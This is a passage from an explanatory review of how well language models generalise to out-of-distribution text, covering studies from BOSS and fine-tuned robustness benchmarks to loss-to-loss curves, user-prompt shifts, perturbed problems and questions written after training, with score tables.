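Yuan and colleagues also prompted Meta's LLaMA-7B and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. All three have long been superseded, so only the pattern of their scores is still of interest.

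With solved examples from the ID set in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored below the fine-tuned models on all five ID tests but above them on 9 of the 15 OOD tests. It scored 74.88 on DynaSent, against 47.38 for T5-large, but trailed the fine-tuned models on all three OOD tests of named-entity recognition. The other OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was ahead on 7 of the 15 OOD tests, and LLaMA-7B on only two or three, depending on which of the two toxicity tables one uses. The OpenAI models' advantage on unfamiliar text therefore did not come from prompting alone.

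On SearchQA, text-davinci-003 scores 12.8 points lower than on SQuAD, while T5-large scores 55.7 points lower. About three quarters of the difference between these gaps comes from text-davinci-003's higher score on SearchQA, the out-of-distribution test, and a quarter from its lower score on SQuAD, so the smaller gap is mostly a real gain in this case.

For some tests the researchers also prompted models with solved examples from the OOD dataset itself, which allows something like a same-test gap for prompting. The source of the examples made little difference, although examples from the test's own source ought to help. On SemEval, text-davinci-003 scored 65.14 with tweets as examples and 68.88 with Amazon reviews. On DynaSent, it scored 75.74 with DynaSent examples and 74.88 with Amazon reviews. Perhaps a handful of examples mainly shows the model what form the answer should take. Yuan and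 colleagues add that nobody knows which of these datasets were unfamiliar to models pretrained on so much public text.

### Tests that fine-tuned models already pass

BOSS is a collection of shifts on which models do badly. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked instead how many commonly used tests are still hard. They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and arrived at 101 pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and averaged three runs of each.

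In 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the ID test and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD test. A small model met this criterion for most of these pairs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that further work on these pairs is unlikely to reveal much about robustness. The criterion is generous, since only one of 19 models has to meet it and it allows a fall from 97% to 94%, which doubles the error rate. But a 3-point loss is still much smaller than the gaps in BOSS.

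The two studies report consistent results. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI do well on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. In Yuan and colleagues' trials, the model trained on MNLI lost only 2.1 points on SNLI, which they did not include in BOSS.

Many other pairs remained hard for all 19 models, including nearly all the pairs for paraphrase recognition and for checking claims against evidence. No reading comprehension model both scored above 90 ID and kept a similar score OOD. The lowest scores were on challenge sets. Among inference models with at least 85% ID accuracy, the best scores on ANLI's three rounds were 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6, 26 to 43 points below the same models' ID scores. Sentiment models, by contrast, lost at most about 2 points on their challenge sets. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), ANLI was still challenging for Llama 3.1 with 405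 billion parameters.

Gupta and colleagues examined the effect of model size more closely with CheckList, a method that tests basic skills one at a time, such as handling negation or synonyms. When recognising duplicate questions, all 19 models scored above 89% on the standard test, but their CheckList scores went as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off, and on several skills accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters did no better than T5 with 11 billion.

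Better fine-tuning data gave more promising results. The researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI instead of the older inference datasets. Its ID accuracy was only 78.3%, but its accuracy no longer fell sharply on HANS, a challenge set in which the words shared by two sentences suggest the wrong answer. The best models trained on older data had scored about 70% on two of the three parts of HANS.

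They also found that automatic attacks, which alter a text until a model gets it wrong, often change the correct answer. For three of the five attack methods they tried on MNLI, this happened in about 40% of cases on average, as judged by GPT-4 with an estimated error of 10 to 20%. A model marked wrong on such an item may therefore have answered correctly. AdvCivil comes from an attack of this general kind, but Yuan and colleagues had three people remove the items whose label no longer fitted.

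### Does one OOD result predict another?

The choice of OOD test would matter less if results on different tests were correlated, because a model that beat expectations on ANLI would probably do so on other tests too. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether they are, using natural language inference and eight models: four sizes of OPT, three of OLMo2, and SmolLM 3B. They fine-tuned each model three times on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and measured its accuracy on eight datasets at many points during training. They removed the "neutral" label, so guessing scores 50%.

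OOD scores tend to rise and fall with the ID score, which would make any two OOD tests look related. To remove this effect, the researchers calculated effective robustness on each OOD test, fitting the trend to different points in one model's training rather than to different models. They then correlated effective robustness between each pair of OOD tests. A correlation near 1 means that the model scores above the trend on both tests at the same points in training, and one near −1 means that it scores above the trend on one test when it scores below it on the other.

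The correlations vary widely. For models trained on MNLI, the correlation between SNLI and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, was 0.78 for SmolLM 3B, −0.57 for the largest OPT model and −0.88 for the largest OLMo2 model. The correlation between ANLI and PAWS was positive for all eight models when they were trained on MNLI, between 0.31 and 0.85, but ranged from −0.17 to 0.97 when they were trained on SNLI. The correlations did not get stronger as models got larger.

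These figures describe fluctuations within a training run. They don't show that a model that beats another on one test will do worse than it on the next. The accuracies themselves are more consistent, with the largest OPT, the largest OLMo2 and SmolLM 3B usually performing best on both ID and OOD tests. The study also covers only one task, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the test data was in the models' pretraining data.

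Even when models are compared on ordinary accuracy, their ranking can reverse from one test to another. SmolLM 3B is much newer than OPT and has a tenth of the parameters of the largest version. After training on MNLI, SmolLM scored 94.8 on SNLI and 68.7 on PAWS, while the largest OPT scored 86.8 and 48.6, which suggests that something other than size made the difference. But on SciTail, a dataset of school science questions, SmolLM scored 52.6, close to guessing, and the largest OPT scored 74.7.

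## Large language models, 2022 to 2026: training data, size and shifts in use

The earlier studies fine-tuned each model on a known dataset, so it was fairly clear which text was out-of-distribution (OOD). A large language model has been trained on much of the public web, so hardly any ordinary genre is certain to be new to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that true OOD data is hard to define for such models, and therefore begins with a toy case. It adds typos to some of the words in a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. The typos are certainly new to a model trained only on the original stories, but such a model is very different from the ones people use.

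The web also contains many test sets, often with their answers. If an OOD test has leaked into the pretraining data, the OOD score is too high and the gap looks smaller than it is. If the ID test has leaked, the gap looks larger. Researchers can't correct for either leak without knowing the training data, which most developers don't publish.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

The early evidence in favour of prompting comes from Awadalla and colleagues, who compared more than 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters and found that prompted models had higher effective robustness. When they fine-tuned GPT models, effective robustness fell as the number of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024, perhaps because the models became too specialised in SQuAD.

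The number of parameters mattered much less. To hold the pretraining text fixed, Awadalla and colleagues compared BERT models with each other and GPT-2 models with each other, all fine-tuned on SQuAD. They found no strong correlation between size and effective robustness. This is little evidence about prompted models, and LLaMA-7B's results on BOSS showed that prompting doesn't guarantee good OOD scores.

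### Loss-to-loss curves

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of data and size more directly. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. For test questions, they counted only the loss on the correct answer.

A loss-to-loss curve shows how a model's losses on two datasets fall together. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint becomes a point on a chart, with its loss on one dataset on the horizontal axis and its loss on the other on the vertical axis. As training goes on, the points move towards the bottom left. They lie close to a curve of this form:

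L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y estimate the lowest losses that any amount of training on the same data could reach, and K and κ are fitted to the points. The curve plays the same role as the trend line in effective robustness. If a change in training moves the points onto a new curve, the same improvement on one dataset comes with a different improvement on the other. If the points stay on the old curve, the change only affects how far the model gets along that curve.

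Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time and compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. Their three main pretraining collections were FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and a version of The Pile (a mixture of many kinds of text) without copyrighted works. Their own models had 59 million to 420 million parameters and used two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba. They also included public models with up to 20 billion parameters.

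Changing the pretraining data moved the curve about ten times as far as changing the model's size or architecture. The area between the original and new curves was 0.22 for data, 0.02 for size and 0.02 for architecture.

Two of their Llama models show how much the training data can matter. Both have 417 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu and the other from C4. Their average loss on five collections of general text is the same, 3.58. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. On HellaSwag, which tests for the most plausible continuation of a short description, the C4 model has a slightly lower loss, 2.95 against 3.02. Each model does better on tests that suit its training text, and neither is more robust in general.

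A larger model trained on the same text moves further along the same curve, so its loss falls on both datasets. The gap between the two losses narrows only where the curve is steep enough that L_y falls faster than L_x. Whether a larger model narrows the gap therefore depends on the pretraining data, which is consistent with RoBERTa's advantage over BERT Large.

The study has no matched in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, so it doesn't measure an out-of-distribution gap in the usual sense. Instead, the researchers paired general text with a variety of tasks. Loss also doesn't always track accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one Mamba model's loss followed the curve although its accuracy never rose above guessing. The researchers directly tested the effect of size only on their own small models. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but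 that is an extrapolation.

### Why larger models may keep rare skills

Average loss can hide what a model learns about rare kinds of text, because such text contributes so little to the average. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that greater size helps models learn these rare kinds of text.

They began with a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. Each task depends on a number of features, and a network of width N has room for N of them. The best such network keeps the features with the highest utility:

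utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to it

Suppose one feature has an importance of 0.5 for a task that makes up 10% of the data, and another has an importance of 1 for a task that makes up 1%. Their utilities are 0.05 and 0.01. A network with room for only one keeps the feature for the more common task, however much data it is trained on, while a wider network can keep both.

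Besides having room, a network must retain what it learns from examples it rarely sees. Each batch of training examples changes the weights a little. A small network never fully learns the common tasks, so these keep causing large changes, which overwrite whatever it learned from the last rare example. In a larger network, the common tasks soon cause only small changes, so what it learned from one rare example survives until the next one arrives.

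Huang and colleagues pretrained OLMo models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in. In one task, the model had to work out an arbitrary order among 100 tokens. The other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also solved examples held back from training. Models learned less when the same number of examples came in larger, more widely separated groups.

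If an unfamiliar genre is one that was rare in pretraining, this mechanism would give larger models an advantage on it. The experiment doesn't test that, because the held-back examples come from the same artificial tasks as the training examples. The experiment also doesn't conflict with the loss-to-loss results, since a model further along its curve may have learned more of the rare tasks. Huang and colleagues say that adding examples of a rare task might be more efficient than adding parameters, and they call their explanation incomplete. The mechanism may also make size look more useful on unfamiliar text than it is, because a larger model could retain a leaked test question that a smaller one forgets.

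### Shifts in what users ask

Companies often fine-tune a model on past requests from their users and then use it on new requests. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum studied this using WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models. They divided the English requests by date, location and type of user, based on how early people started using the service and how often they used it. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B on 27 sets of requests and answers each, producing 81 models.

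They tested these models in 192 shifts, such as training on requests from Tokyo and testing on requests from California. In each shift, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on requests from the test group. Both models answered 100 requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The comparison therefore resembles a same-test gap.

The headline result, a "73% average loss", means that the models trained on other data lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. It doesn't measure how much worse their answers were, because a model whose answers were always slightly worse could lose every comparison.

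| Shift | Qwen2.5 7B: lost / won / tied (%) | Qwen2.5 14B: lost / won / tied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44.1 / 35.5 / 17.7 | 45.1 / 35.7 / 16.3 |
| User group | 87.8 / 1.7 / 8.8 | 89.2 / 1.7 / 7.3 |
| Location | 88.5 / 1.0 / 8.6 | 88.3 / 1.1 / 8.7 |

Doubling the number of parameters barely changed the advantage of training on the right users' requests. Each model was compared only with an oracle of its own size, so the larger one may still have given better answers than the smaller one.

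The loss rates for user groups and locations are surprisingly high. By the study's measures, requests differed less between user groups than between time periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. One reason may be that the time splits are milder by design, since the oracle's training data cover the earlier months as well as the test month. Another may be that the oracle trained on near-copies of the test requests, which would exaggerate its advantage. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that frequent users often sent variations of the same template.

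### Reworded and altered problems

Some researchers keep a known question and change only its wording or details. This shift is narrower than taking questions from a new source, but it makes the cause of an error easier to identify.

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made such changes to grade-school maths problems and tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on them. They measured the percentage of problems on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which can differ from the drop in accuracy. If ten answers out of 100 became wrong and ten others became right, the score would be 20% but accuracy would be unchanged.

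| Change to the problem | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Replaced words, such as synonyms | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Singaporean English | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. Their figures are somewhat more favourable to size, since the 70B model was also much steadier than the 8B model when they replaced words or changed the style. Negation is different because it often changes the correct answer, so the model has to solve a new problem. The 405B model did not improve on the 70B model, but with about 100 problems per change, differences of a few points are mostly noise.

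Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better on the maths problems. GPT-5 averaged 1.6% overall and 7% on negation. On an instruction-following test, however, it averaged 8.8% overall and 23% on negation, about the same as the older models.

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested whether models answer questions about cause and effect by reasoning or by relying on familiar words. They replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as X1 and X2. Questions in CLadder, their main test, include the probabilities needed for the answer, so the names shouldn't matter. CRASS covers what would have happened in a different situation, and e-CARE covers everyday causes. The smaller models below have 3.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones 70 billion to about a trillion.

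| Test | Models | Original | With placeholders | Point gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Smaller | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 | 12.3% |
| CLadder | Larger | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 10.4% |
| CRASS | Smaller | 74.8 | 47.8 | 27.0 | 36.1% |
| CRASS | Larger | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 | 32.3% |
| e-CARE | Smaller | 68.3 | 57.2 | 11.1 | 16.3% |
| e-CARE | Larger | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 | 22.3% |

The larger models score higher on the altered questions in all three tests, but the gap doesn't consistently narrow. On CRASS it widens in points but narrows as a share of the original score. On e-CARE it widens by both measures, although the smaller models' scores couldn't fall much, since a model that guesses gets about 50%.

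These groups mix models from different developers, so comparisons within a family are better evidence of the effect of size, and they show no consistent effect. From Qwen2.5 14B to 72B, the gap narrows on CLadder (8.6 to 5.2 points) and widens on CRASS (20.9 to 33.6). From Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B, it widens on CLadder (6.2 to 9.8) and narrows on CRASS (30.7 to 22.3). On e-CARE, it widens in both families.

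The placeholders probably also removed information needed to answer some questions in CRASS and e-CARE, where Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. They made some CLadder questions ungrammatical, such as "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" The models also had to answer without first working through the problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had smaller gaps than the larger models' average on all three tests (3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points), though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

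*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a short puzzle about Alice's family: given how many brothers and sisters she has, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is a sister too. Accuracy varied widely across variations of the puzzle that were no harder. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than conventional ones, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly. Many of the models that failed had high scores on standard tests, and Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that leaked test questions may explain those scores. Both reasoning models are old by now, so the result may not hold for current ones.

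### Questions written after training

The most direct way to guard against leaks is to use questions written after the model was trained. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) did this with clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 67.0% of all clues since 1984 and 65.0% of those that aired after its training data ended, so memorised clues can't explain most of its score. The new clues still ask largely about established general knowledge, so they test new wording more than new content. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% and 95% on two samples of 300 clues, but the cut-off date was chosen for Qwen2.5, and the later clues may not have been new to Opus 4.8.

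In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on puzzles from an online forum. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, solving 74.8% of 255 puzzles, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.1%. Fifty-six of the puzzles appeared after the training data cutoffs of six of the nine models. Sharma and colleagues call this group a useful check, not a decisive test, partly because newer puzzles may be harder or easier than older ones. A score of 75% on 56 puzzles also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

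Neither study measures how the gap changes with size. Noever and McKee tested Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on a general sample of clues, but of these three they report results on new clues only for the 14B model. Sharma and colleagues compared different products, not sizes of one model. No study appears to have tested several sizes of a current frontier model on both familiar and newly written questions yet.

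In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared different sizes of OLMo 2, an older family of models whose training data are public. They wrote some multiple-choice questions from web text in the training data and others about events after the models' release.

| OLMo 2 | Facts in the training data | Later events | Point gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
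| 13B | 74.3 | 36.4 | 38.0 | 51.1% | 2.5 |
| 32B | 80.2 | 43.8 | 36.4 | 45.4% | 2.8 |

As with T5 on GLUE-X, both scores rise with model size while the gap in points barely changes, so the relative drop shrinks and the error ratio grows. But this is mainly a gap in knowledge, because a model's training data cannot include events that happened after training. Ye and colleagues also removed every question about later events that any of the three models could answer without seeing the options. This filter excluded facts the models might have learned in training, but it also made the remaining questions unusually hard for these three models, so the size of the gap depends partly on the filter.
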